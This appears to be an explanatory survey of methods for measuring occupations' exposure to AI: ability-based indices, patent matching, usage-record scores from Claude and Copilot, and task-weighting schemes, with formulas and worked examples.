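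Some occupations ranked high in the draft whichever AI category advanced. Airline pilots, surgeons and air traffic controllers were in the top ten for image recognition, speech recognition and video games. One possible reason is that the draft describes adding up the effects over all abilities and does not mention dividing by the total weight. A plain sum would give high scores to jobs that demand a high level of many abilities, almost regardless of the weights.

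The researchers also tested the early scores against a list of occupations whose definitions the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency for employment data, planned to update in 2018. Occupations with higher scores were more likely to be on the list, but the correlation was 0.07, so the scores accounted for about half of one percent of the variation. The result was statistically significant, but readers can infer very little from it about any particular occupation.

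Only the weights changed between the 2021 and 2023 versions of the index, so their effect is easier to isolate. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.979, yet only four occupations appear in both top-twenty lists: judges, arbitrators, clinical psychologists and college history teachers. The number of college teaching occupations in the top twenty rose from one to fourteen, while accountants, actuaries and financial managers dropped out. Legal services replaced securities firms as the most exposed industry. The lists can differ this much despite the high correlation because scores in the upper half of the ranking are close together. The highest 2021 score is only 1.53 standard deviations above the average, so a small change in score can move an occupation many places. The choice of version therefore makes little difference when comparing broad groups of workers, but it strongly affects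 a list of the "most exposed jobs".

### Updating without new task labels

A researcher can update an ability index by changing ten weights and recomputing, whereas updating a task-based score requires rating the tasks again. In the example above, setting the weight on image recognition to zero cuts the telephone agent's score from 1.14 to 0.63 and the jeweler's from 0.67 to 0.23. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) used the same approach for both image generation and language modeling.

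Reweighting is easy, but it leaves the rest of the measure unchanged. The relatedness scores still reflect what survey respondents thought before ChatGPT existed. The list of applications is also fixed. The 2017 list had a category for writing computer programs, but the ten applications of 2021 do not, so no choice of weights can give programming its own effect. A researcher can only raise the weight on language modeling and hope that it stands in for the missing capabilities.

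The index also cannot show uniform improvement in AI. If every application became twice as capable and a researcher doubled all ten weights, every raw score would double but the standardized scores would stay the same. The index can only show that some applications have improved relative to others. This limitation matters to users such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, uses the AIOE as one of five inputs and dates its data to 2020.

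### Cognitive work scores high whatever AI can do

All ten applications are software that handles games, images, text or sound, and none of them moves physical objects. Respondents would naturally relate them more to comprehension and reasoning than to stamina or a steady hand, so the formula gives high scores to occupations whose abilities are mostly mental. The correlation of 0.979 shows that dropping nine of the ten applications hardly changes the overall ranking, as one would expect if the index mostly measures how cognitive a job is.

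In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai argues that the AIOE and the GPT-4 task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues both largely relabel the cognitive content of work and do not capture exposure specific to AI.

Language models mostly affect cognitive work, so a good measure of exposure to them should be correlated with it. This correlation becomes a problem when researchers use the scores to look for AI's effects. Anything else that changes office work, such as a fall in demand for consultants, will also produce a difference between high-scoring and low-scoring occupations, and the index gives no way to distinguish that difference from an effect of AI.

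AIOE scores also cannot show which of a bookkeeping clerk's 28 tasks are exposed, because the calculation uses ability ratings rather than tasks. Two jobs with the same ability ratings get the same score, even if one consists of drafting letters and the other of calming angry customers.

### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

The AIOE does not measure whether AI will replace workers or assist them. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar scores, but few people expect AI to affect them in the same way. Pizzinelli and his colleagues at the IMF tried to separate such cases by estimating each occupation's potential for complementarity, the chance that AI will support workers instead of replacing them.

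They based this on O*NET's descriptions of working conditions, again without rating AI. They reasoned that society will be slower to hand work to an unsupervised machine if, for example, mistakes are dangerous. They chose 11 of the 57 items in the work context questionnaire and added the job zone, O*NET's five-step scale of how much education and training an occupation requires.

| Component | O*NET items | What raises the score |
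|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion; public speaking | More of either |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes; for others' health | More responsibility |
| Physical conditions | Work outdoors; physical closeness to others | More of either |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors; freedom of decisions; frequency of decisions | Graver errors, more decisions and more freedom in making them |
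| Routine | Degree of automation; structured or unstructured work | Less automation, less structure |
| Skills | Job zone | More education and training |

The items in each component are averaged, the six components are averaged in turn, and the result, θ (theta), is a number between 0 and 1. It ranges from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The adjusted index, C-AIOE, is:

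$$\text{C-AIOE}_k = \text{AIOE}_k \times \big(1 - (\theta_k - \theta_{\min})\big)$$

Here $\theta_{\min}$ is the lowest complementarity value, 0.31. If three occupations each have a raw exposure of 1.00, the one with the lowest complementarity stays at 1.00, one with the median value falls to 0.73, and one with the highest falls to 0.53. The adjustment therefore removes at most 47% of an occupation's exposure. It works as intended only on positive scores. In the standardized AIOE, occupations below the average have negative scores, and multiplying those by 0.53 would raise them toward the average.

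The adjustment reorders the broad occupational groups. Managers and professionals have high exposure but also high complementarity, so their scores fall. Clerical workers are about as exposed as managers but have little complementarity, so they have the highest adjusted scores. Pizzinelli and colleagues applied both indices to workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. The two rich countries were more exposed on the original index because more of their workers are in professional and managerial jobs. The adjustment narrowed this gap but did not close it. Within countries, high earners were more likely to hold exposed jobs with high complementarity, while exposed jobs with low complementarity were spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution.

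The weak point is the choice of items, which the researchers acknowledge was their own judgment. They dropped each component in turn and found that no single one drove the results. This gives some reassurance about the weighting, but it can't show that the items measure complementarity. Working outdoors, for example, raises θ because a machine that replaced the worker would need expensive hardware, but that doesn't mean AI will help the worker. Much of θ seems to measure protection from replacement, and only some of it, such as the education component, relates to whether a worker could use AI well.

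One item is the questionnaire's "How automated is your current job?", which bookkeeping clerks answered very differently from one another. It makes up only a twelfth of θ, so any distortion it causes is limited.

The researchers note that this protection may not last, because AI could replace workers even in jobs with heavy responsibility as it becomes more precise and people trust it more. They also test versions of the index that weight complementarity differently. They caution that high complementarity does not protect a worker who lacks the skills to work with AI, even if demand for the occupation grows.

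### Webb's patent index

Webb's 2020 index is based on patents. He defined AI as two kinds of machine learning: supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. He then collected patents that fit this definition and used software to extract verb-object pairs from their titles. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports about 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents.

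Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from both patent titles and O*NET's task statements. For example, a patent titled "Method for matching documents using a neural network" would give the pair "match, document," and the bookkeeping task "Match order forms with invoices" gives "match, form." Because the nouns differ, he used a hierarchy of concepts to group them by meaning. If forms count as a kind of document, the two pairs match.

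A task scores higher if more of the patent pairs match pairs in the task. Webb then averaged the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by a combination of O*NET's frequency, importance and relevance ratings. Including relevance lowers the weight of a task such as payroll preparation, which is important to the bookkeeping clerks who do it but is not part of every clerk's job. According to Steele and Cruz, the resulting score is the average percentage of patent pairs that appear in an occupation's tasks. The scores average 0.42 percent and have a maximum of 1.49 percent, so even the most exposed occupation overlaps with only a small part of AI invention, and the scores are useful mainly for ranking occupations.

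Brookings praised the method for replacing subjective claims about AI with precise, objective ones. It doesn't require anyone to imagine what a model could do, and anyone with the same patents and software should get the same answer. But the scores are objective only as a measure of similar wording. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), which proposes a newer patent-based index, notes that matching pairs from a dictionary has limitations, one of which is that a pair drops the context needed to tell whether two activities are alike. "Detect, damage" could come from a patent for software that inspects photographs of bridges and from the task of a mechanic who has to crawl under a truck. A patent and a task may also describe the same work with different verbs and never match.

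A patent is also evidence that someone thought an invention was worth protecting, not that it works or that a firm will buy it. Steele and Cruz point out that developers are likely to patent innovations that depend on hardware. The index therefore gives more weight to those innovations and less to tasks that general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT can do. The patents Webb used also predate ChatGPT by at least two years. Newer patents might not fully solve the problem, because one language model can draft a lease, translate a menu and summarize a meeting without a separate patent for each use.

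This emphasis may explain why Rai finds that Webb's scores, unlike the AIOE, do not largely repeat the cognitive content of jobs. That is an advantage for studying AI as inventors pursued it in the 2010s, when image recognition and machine control were prominent, but closer to a defect for studying language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used Webb's index alongside the measures of Felten and Brynjolfsson and their colleagues because each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do.

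## Exposure measured from records of AI use

Raters, ability surveys and patent titles give indirect evidence about what AI could do for an occupation. Companies that run AI chatbots have more direct evidence in their users' conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Microsoft, which makes Copilot, have both matched samples of conversations to O\*NET's descriptions of work and used the matches to calculate scores. The scores still depend on rules that the researchers chose, and Anthropic's also depend on the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

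### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic began by mapping which tasks people bring to Claude. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed one million Claude Free and Pro conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. They used Clio, a tool that has Claude classify the conversations and shows researchers only aggregated results.

Claude had to match each conversation to the most relevant of nearly 20,000 task statements. Handa and colleagues therefore had Clio arrange the tasks in a tree, with broad groups at the top, and Claude worked down the branches to a single task. If someone pastes in two lists of payments and asks which ones don't match, Claude might choose the bookkeeping clerks' task "Reconcile records of bank transactions," but it could reasonably choose a similar task from another occupation. The researchers also tried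 assigning several tasks to each conversation and got very similar overall results.

"Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?" (Handa et al., 2025) counted a task as in use if it appeared in at least 15 Claude conversations from at least five accounts. By this measure, about 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only about 4% in at least three-quarters. Physical therapists had AI use in 25% of their tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

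About 57% of occupations had AI use in at least 10% of their tasks. Handa and colleagues compared this with the 2023 estimate that 80% of workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and concluded that adoption was lower than predicted. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of occupations and the second is a share of workers.

Clio also sorted the conversations by how people worked with Claude. In 43%, which the researchers classed as automation, the user handed over the task or only passed error messages back for Claude to fix. In the other 57%, classed as augmentation, the user refined a draft with Claude, learned something or had work checked. The true share of augmentation could be higher, because users may rewrite Claude's answers after leaving the chat.

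In January 2026, Anthropic extended the mapping, weighting each task by its importance in the job and Claude's success rate on it. Claude was proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

### The observed exposure formula

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines Anthropic's usage records with the 2023 ratings. Its measure, observed exposure, is meant to show which of the tasks that language models could speed up already involve automated use at work. It draws on work-related conversations with Claude and on API traffic (requests that other software sends directly to Claude) from August and November 2025.

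Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the score for a task as a product of three terms:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[U_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times m_i$$

The third term gives automated use more weight than assistance:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{C_i \, s_i + P_i}{C_i + P_i}$$

- $r_i$ is the observed exposure of task $i$.
- $U_i$ is the number of work-related uses. The first term is 1 if there are at least 100 and 0 otherwise.
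- $\beta_i$ is the 2023 score of Eloundou and colleagues: 1 for an E1 task, 0.5 for E2 and 0 for E0. The second term, the feasibility filter, is therefore 0 for every E0 task.
- $m_i$ is the automation factor, which runs from 0.5 to 1.
- $C_i$ is the number of work-related conversations with Claude, and $s_i$ is the share of them that count as automated.
- $P_i$ is the number of API uses, all of which count as automated.

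The table applies the formula to four tasks with invented numbers.

| Task | Conversations | Share automated | API uses | 2023 rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customer complaints | 600 | 50% | 400 | E1 | 0.85 |
| Explain tax rules to clients | 100 | 0% | 0 | E2 | 0.50 |
| Translate museum labels | 99 | 100% | 0 | E1 | 0 |
| Grade students' essays | 30,000 | 80% | 20,000 | E0 | 0 |

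A task's score is either zero or at least 0.5. Uses after the hundredth don't raise it, and an E2 task that passes the filter gets the same credit as an E1 task. The scores therefore reflect whether people use Claude for a task and how much they delegate, but not how often they use it.

Massenkoff and McCrory average the task scores within each occupation, weighting each task by the estimated time it takes. They acknowledge that every step involved a judgment call, including setting the minimum usage and giving augmentation half credit. When they recomputed the scores under many alternatives, the ranking of occupations barely changed. This check covers only the ranking, so the scores themselves could still change a good deal.

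### What the scores look like

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Most scores are low. Steele and Cruz report an average of 0.08 across occupations, and Mouchel and colleagues count 1,354 of 17,992 tasks with a positive score, or about 7.5%.

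Massenkoff and McCrory emphasize the gap between these figures and the 2023 ratings. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33%. Some of the gap is unused potential. For example, the 2023 ratings class authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but the researchers never observed Claude doing this. The formula also widens the gap because it gives half credit for augmentation and omits use of other companies' AI.

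In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used newer data from the spring of 2026 and replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, but it described observed exposure as earlier work. Anthropic last updated the index's public dashboard on June 26, 2026.

### The feasibility filter ties the scores to 2023

If GPT-4 rated a task E0 in 2023, its observed exposure is zero no matter how much people now use AI for it. The essay-grading task in the table would score 0.94 without this filter. This case is realistic because the 2023 rubric told raters to treat grading as unexposed when it amounts to a final decision about someone. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves give grading homework as an example of something AI can do.

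According to Steele and Cruz, the filter removes about 44% of tasks, which matches the share that GPT-4 rated E0. With the human ratings from the same study, it would have removed about 53%. Observed exposure therefore depends on who rated the tasks as well as when they were rated. The 34 occupations that had no exposed tasks under any 2023 measure, such as stonemasons and dishwashers, will keep a score of zero until Anthropic replaces the ratings.

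The filter keeps many false matches out of the scores by excluding tasks that are mostly physical work. When someone asks Claude why a car won't start, for example, the conversation may be matched to a mechanic's repair task, although Claude does not repair the car. But raters also chose E0 for other reasons, such as legal limits on who may do the work, and they had a much weaker model in mind. Current systems can browse the web and work through long tasks on their own, so some of those ratings are probably out of date.

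The filter could hide many tasks even though E0 tasks accounted for only 3% of Claude usage in data from four earlier Economic Index reports, because the measure counts tasks, not volume. Mouchel and colleagues report that 100 uses is about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies roughly four million uses in the data. Three percent of that is 120,000 uses, enough in principle for 1,200 tasks to reach the 100-use minimum. The real number must be much smaller, since some of those uses are personal and a few popular tasks probably account for many of the rest. Even so, a few hundred tasks would be a large addition to the 1,354 that have a score.

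The filter also makes observed exposure a poor check on the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no task rated E0 can have a positive score, so the measure can't reveal tasks that people use AI for but the ratings missed. The 3% figure is better evidence that the ratings and actual use broadly agree, because Massenkoff and McCrory computed it without the filter.

Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed exposure to grow toward the theoretical limit as adoption spreads. The formula currently bases that limit on GPT-4's ratings, from early 2023, of what was possible. They suggest updating these ratings as one possible improvement.

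### Microsoft's applicability score

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, analyzed 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half were a random sample. The other half came from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers used these to check how well the AI had done. The study did not use the 2023 ratings as an input.

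One study matched AI conversations to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which many occupations share, rather than to tasks. A conversation about answering a customer's question therefore counts for every occupation whose workers answer customers' questions. The study also classified each conversation twice, once by what the user wanted to accomplish and once by what the AI did. If a café owner asks why the dishwasher is leaking, the user's goal is to repair equipment, while the AI's action is to explain technical details. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

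To classify a conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o first summarized the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of an O\*NET activity. The researchers ranked all 332 activities by how close their wording was to the summaries. GPT-4o then went down the list 20 activities at a time and marked whether each one applied. An average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's side.

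Tomlinson and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 195 conversations, using a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between GPT-4o and people. They attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, which often leave no single right answer.

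For each occupation, the score on the user's side is:

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_{ij}$$

- $f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of all Copilot use. An activity below 0.05% contributes nothing.
- $c_j$ is the completion rate, the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked for, as judged by a language model.
- $s_j$ is the scope, the share of conversations in which the AI showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
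- $w_{ij}$ is the weight of activity $j$ in occupation $i$, based on O\*NET's task ratings.

Suppose an occupation has a weight of 0.6 on writing reports and 0.4 on operating a crane. If people often use Copilot for writing, with a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.5, writing contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Crane work falls below the usage threshold and adds nothing, so the score is 0.27. The researchers calculate a second score from the AI's actions, giving less weight to activities that involve physical tasks, and average the two scores.

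The 0.05% threshold was chosen to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered. This makes the scores useful for comparing occupations, but the absolute numbers depend heavily on the threshold, so a score of 0.30 does not mean AI can do 30% of a job.

Interpreters and translators, writers and authors, and mathematicians are among the highest-scoring occupations. The table gives the extremes among broader groups.

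| Highest-scoring groups | Score | Lowest-scoring groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 | Forest and conservation workers | 0.03 |
| Sales representatives, services | 0.35 | Plant and system operators | 0.04 |
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 | Grounds maintenance workers | 0.04 |
| Mathematical science occupations | 0.32 | Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |
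| Tour and travel guides | 0.32 | Extraction workers | 0.05 |

Some results in between are odd. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29, and people who serve food and drinks score 0.20, above lawyers and judges at 0.17. This is probably because the activities are broad enough to group together different kinds of work. For example, waiters and call center agents both respond to customers, but a chatbot can stand in only for the call center agent.

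Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, score 0.06, while paralegals alone score 0.53 on the GPT-4 ratings. People may have brought little legal work to a free consumer chatbot in 2024, leaving many of the group's activities below the threshold.

The two approaches still give broadly similar results. The applicability scores have an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings across occupations. The scores' correlation with wages is only 0.13, much weaker than in earlier studies, although Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that some of those studies overstated the link by not weighting occupations by employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the applicability scores as one input to its exposure categories.

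### What usage records miss

Each company's records cover only its own users, who use AI for different things. Handa and colleagues found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of Claude conversations, though those occupations employ about 4% of US workers. ChatGPT's users do more writing than Claude's. Because both formulas ignore volume above a threshold, heavy use for coding does not by itself inflate programmers' scores. But the thresholds can't correct for work that never reaches the platform, such as that of lawyers who use specialized legal services. Steele and Cruz partly address this by combining Claude and ChatGPT data from 2025 in their index.

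The records also don't show whether the user holds the job whose tasks they are doing with AI. Handa and colleagues note that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals. Massenkoff and McCrory count only work-related use, which excludes personal meal planning but not a restaurant owner who asks Claude to reconcile a bank statement. That conversation raises the exposure score for bookkeeping clerks, but the owner may need a clerk less as a result or may never have employed one.

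A survey that Anthropic began in April 2026 shows how much users' jobs can differ from the tasks they do with AI. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Presumably the managers were writing, analyzing or coding, and a task-based score counts that work toward other occupations.

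Exposure is also harder to detect in rare tasks, because a task needs at least 100 uses to count, whether three million people do it or three thousand. Workers in a small occupation could use Claude heavily and the occupation could still score zero. O\*NET makes this worse by listing similar duties as separate statements, which divides the recorded uses among them. Massenkoff and McCrory split usage counts across very similar tasks, which prevents all the uses from being assigned to one statement but may leave each with too few to count.

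Use also differs from exposure as the 2023 rubric defines it, since people may use a chatbot without saving half their time. Mouchel and colleagues, who use observed exposure to calibrate a newer index, had seven AI models rate the same tasks. All seven rated 46 tasks as unexposed even though those tasks had positive observed exposure. Where the newer ratings and the usage data conflicted, the task usually involved some drafting or paperwork that AI could help with, but most of the time went to other work.

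Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Copilot's applicability scores rose between January and September 2024, mainly because people used it for a wider range of activities. Tomlinson and colleagues think the mix of users was changing, because individual users' requests became less varied over the same period. A score can therefore rise because different people are using Copilot, even if the AI is no more capable.

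### Why researchers use the records anyway

Usage data are better evidence that AI is useful for a task than that it isn't. A positive score means that people brought that kind of work to an AI system at least 100 times. A zero may mean that AI can't help, that people use another product for the task, or that they haven't tried using AI for it. For this reason, Mouchel and colleagues give zeros less weight in their calibration, especially when the AI models rate the task as exposed.

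Raters in 2023 had to imagine future software to class a task as E2. Usage records contain only what people have already done with AI, so researchers can use them to check which of the raters' guesses have come true on a given platform, but not to determine what will be possible.

Usage records also contain information that the ratings lack. Handa and colleagues found less use in healthcare, and more in science, than the 2023 study had predicted. Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that the older ratings underestimated AI's relevance to proofreaders and software developers. Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4 ratings could identify the tasks people actually use Claude for. Among tasks that had passed the feasibility filter, a task with observed use outranked one without it only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a task was rated E1 or E2 in 2023 is therefore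 almost no help in predicting whether people now use Claude for it.

Anthropic's survey gives a rough idea of how much the usage records leave out. Respondents' estimates of the share of their work AI could do were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, and more than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. They were regular Claude users who had chosen to answer, so they probably know more uses for it than their colleagues do.

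## Turning task ratings into an occupation score

Once every task has a class, researchers still need a single number for the occupation. Most task-based indices use a weighted average:

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{ik} \, s_i}{\sum_i w_{ik}}$$

- $S_k$ is the exposure score of occupation $k$.
- $s_i$ is the score of task $i$, between 0 and 1, which depends on its class.
- $w_{ik}$ is the weight of task $i$ in occupation $k$.

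The formula requires choosing a task score, which is the credit a task gets for its class, and a weight, which is the share of the job the task represents. Researchers who classify every task the same way can still publish very different occupation scores if they choose different task scores or weights.

### Alpha, beta and zeta

Eloundou and colleagues score an E0 task (not exposed) at 0 and an E1 task (exposed to a language model alone) at 1. The open question is how much credit to give an E2 task, which needs added software. If this E2 weight is called $\delta$ (delta), the occupation's score is:

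$$S_k(\delta) = \text{weighted share of E1 tasks} + \delta \times \text{weighted share of E2 tasks}$$

Alpha sets $\delta$ to 0, beta sets it to 0.5 and zeta sets it to 1, so beta is always halfway between the other two. The average occupation has an alpha of 0.14, a beta of 0.30 and a zeta of 0.46 under the 2023 human ratings, and 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55 under GPT-4's ratings.

Eloundou and colleagues describe alpha as a lower bound on exposure and zeta as an upper bound. The range between them covers only uncertainty about added software, not mistakes in the ratings, because a task that raters wrongly put in E0 adds nothing even to zeta.

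Beta's weight of one half is a compromise, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build the software or how much time it would save. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't determine the right weight, because the weight reflects how much unrealized potential an index ought to count. When they vary it from 0 to 1, the number of workers who count as highly exposed changes greatly.

### Three simple ways to weight tasks

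The simplest method gives all tasks the same weight, which makes alpha and zeta plain shares of the task list. Eloundou and colleagues did this for some of their charts but counted core tasks double in most of their occupation averages. Others, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2018, weighted tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings.

A hypothetical building inspector with four tasks shows how much the choice can matter. The last column gives the true share of working time each task takes.

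| Task | Class | Importance | Label | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write inspection reports | E1 | 4.5 | Core | 10% |
| Inspect buildings on site | E0 | 4.0 | Core | 60% |
| Search the agency's permit records | E2 | 3.5 | Core | 20% |
| Write a newsletter for builders | E1 | 2.5 | Supplemental | 10% |

For beta, the task scores are 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. If core tasks count double, the weights are 2, 2, 2 and 1, so beta is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7, or 0.571. With importance weights, it is (4.5 × 1 + 4.0 × 0 + 3.5 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 1) ÷ 14.5, or 0.603. The next table gives all three scores under each set of weights.

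| Task weights | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Core tasks doubled | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.714 |
| Importance | 0.483 | 0.603 | 0.724 |
| Share of time | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first three sets of weights give nearly the same beta, but time shares cut it by about half. AI can't speed up the site inspections, which are one of the four listed tasks but take most of the inspector's week.

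Time shares also make the score easier to interpret. An alpha of 0.20 means that the inspector spends 20% of working time on tasks that a language model alone could do in half the time or less. If the ratings are right, the model could save the inspector at least 10% of the week. The equal-weight alpha of 0.500 can't be converted into time saved in this way.

### Why importance is not time

A task can be very important to a job without taking long. Barbers, for example, rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important but probably spend far more time cutting hair (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating time spent on work tasks*). Conversely, a professor may spend hours on email that matters little to the job.

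Importance weights also differ little from equal weights, because the scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5. The building inspector's most important task gets 31% of the total weight and the least important gets 17%, compared with 25% each under equal weights. The seven bookkeeping tasks in the earlier table range in importance from 3.6 to 4.8, so the most important task counts a third more than the least important.

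This compression arises partly because task lists mostly contain duties that matter, so few ratings fall near the bottom of the scale, and partly because averaging over many workers pulls the scores toward the middle. The scale also starts at 1, so a task that everyone calls "not important" would get a fifth of the weight of one that everyone calls "extremely important." On O\*NET's public scale from 0 to 100, the same task would get no weight, and the inspector's beta would be 0.595 instead of 0.603. The difference is small here and comes only from where the scale starts.

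Giving core tasks double weight uses even less information, since all core tasks count the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that the average core task takes 0.38 hours a day and the average supplemental task 0.25, but whether a task is core or supplemental explains only 1.3% of the variation in their time estimates across 17,525 tasks.

Eloundou and colleagues found that using importance weights did not significantly change their results. This is to be expected because the weights vary so little, so it does not show that time weights would also make no difference. They acknowledged that leaving out a task's relative importance gave some curious results, such as a fairly high exposure score for barbers.

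### Time shares from relevance and frequency

O\*NET records how often workers do a task, which is closer to a measure of time spent than the importance rating is. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016), an early attempt to use these answers, assigned each of the seven frequency options a share of the job. If "hourly or more" was set to 0.1, for example, a task that everyone did hourly made up 10% of the job. The values could differ between jobs because the frequency answers were consistent within a job but could seem contradictory across jobs.

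Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, instead convert each option into a fixed number of times per year.

| Frequency answer | Times per year |
|---|---|
| Task not part of the job | 0 |
| At most once a year | 1 |
| More often than yearly | 4 |
| More often than monthly | 24 |
| More often than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times a day | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

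They multiply each number by the share of workers who gave that answer, counting workers who don't do the task as zero. If 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily and half more often than weekly, the average is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. The task's share of the job is this number divided by the total for all the occupation's tasks:

$$\pi_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

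Here $\mu_i$ is the average number of times a year that workers do task $i$, and $\pi_i$ is its share. Unlike the core label, this method needs no cutoff for relevance. A task that half of workers never do gets half the weight it would get if everyone did it.

The method's main weakness is that it treats every occurrence of every task as equally long. Suppose the inspector visits sites and searches permit records several times a day, writes reports daily and works on the newsletter more often than weekly. The method then gives site visits and record searches 41% each, although a visit takes three times as long as a search. As a result, beta is 0.39 instead of 0.30.

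Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that the method may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. To test how much this matters, they assumed that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They argue that frequency dominates because it varies by a factor of 2,080, while durations probably differ by no more than a factor of ten. But the test gives all non-routine tasks the same extra length, so it can't show what happens when some take ten minutes and others take a week.

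The shares can also be imprecise. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that paying wages makes up 17.5% of a farm labor contractor's work, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%. This interval reflects only sampling error in the survey, not any error from the assumption of equal durations.

### Hours estimated with a language model

O\*NET lacks task durations, so some researchers ask a language model to estimate them. Mouchel and colleagues report that Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the time spent on each task for their observed exposure scores. Mouchel and colleagues use Bouquet and Sheffi's shares for their own index.

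Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first asked a model for task durations directly, but combined with O\*NET's frequencies, the answers added up to more hours than people work. They therefore asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 only which task in each pair within an occupation takes longer to do once, and used the answers to rank the tasks by length. A program then searched for durations that matched this ranking and together filled a seven-hour day. If several solutions were possible, it chose the one with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks. For 64% of occupations, no solution met all the conditions, so the researchers had to drop the ranking for at least one task.

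Fifty-two workers in five occupations, including lawyers and customer service representatives, ranked tasks by length as a check on the method. The method's ranking agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's ranking did. This is reasonable evidence that the model can distinguish long tasks from short ones, but the workers did not report how they divide their week, so the final time shares have not been tested against actual hours.

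The two time-based methods can also disagree sharply. Rankings of tasks by frequency alone correlated significantly with the estimates of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was negative (−0.32). If their estimates are right, frequent tasks tend to be so short that frequency is a poor guide to time spent. Neither team had recorded hours that could show which method is more accurate, so a score weighted by either method is better used as a check on simpler scores than as a replacement for them.

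### What time weights do to the ranking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time weights with counting core tasks double, using task ratings from an updated version of the 2023 rubric. Time weights lowered exposure for most occupations, because the exposed tasks were short ones such as keeping records, but raised it for the most exposed occupations. The table gives the share of tasks exposed when core tasks count double and the estimated share of working time exposed.

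| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as writing treatment plans and maintaining records, but they spend most of their time on massage. Actuaries have many short tasks that involve other people, such as explaining contract changes to customers, and a few long analytical tasks that a language model could speed up.

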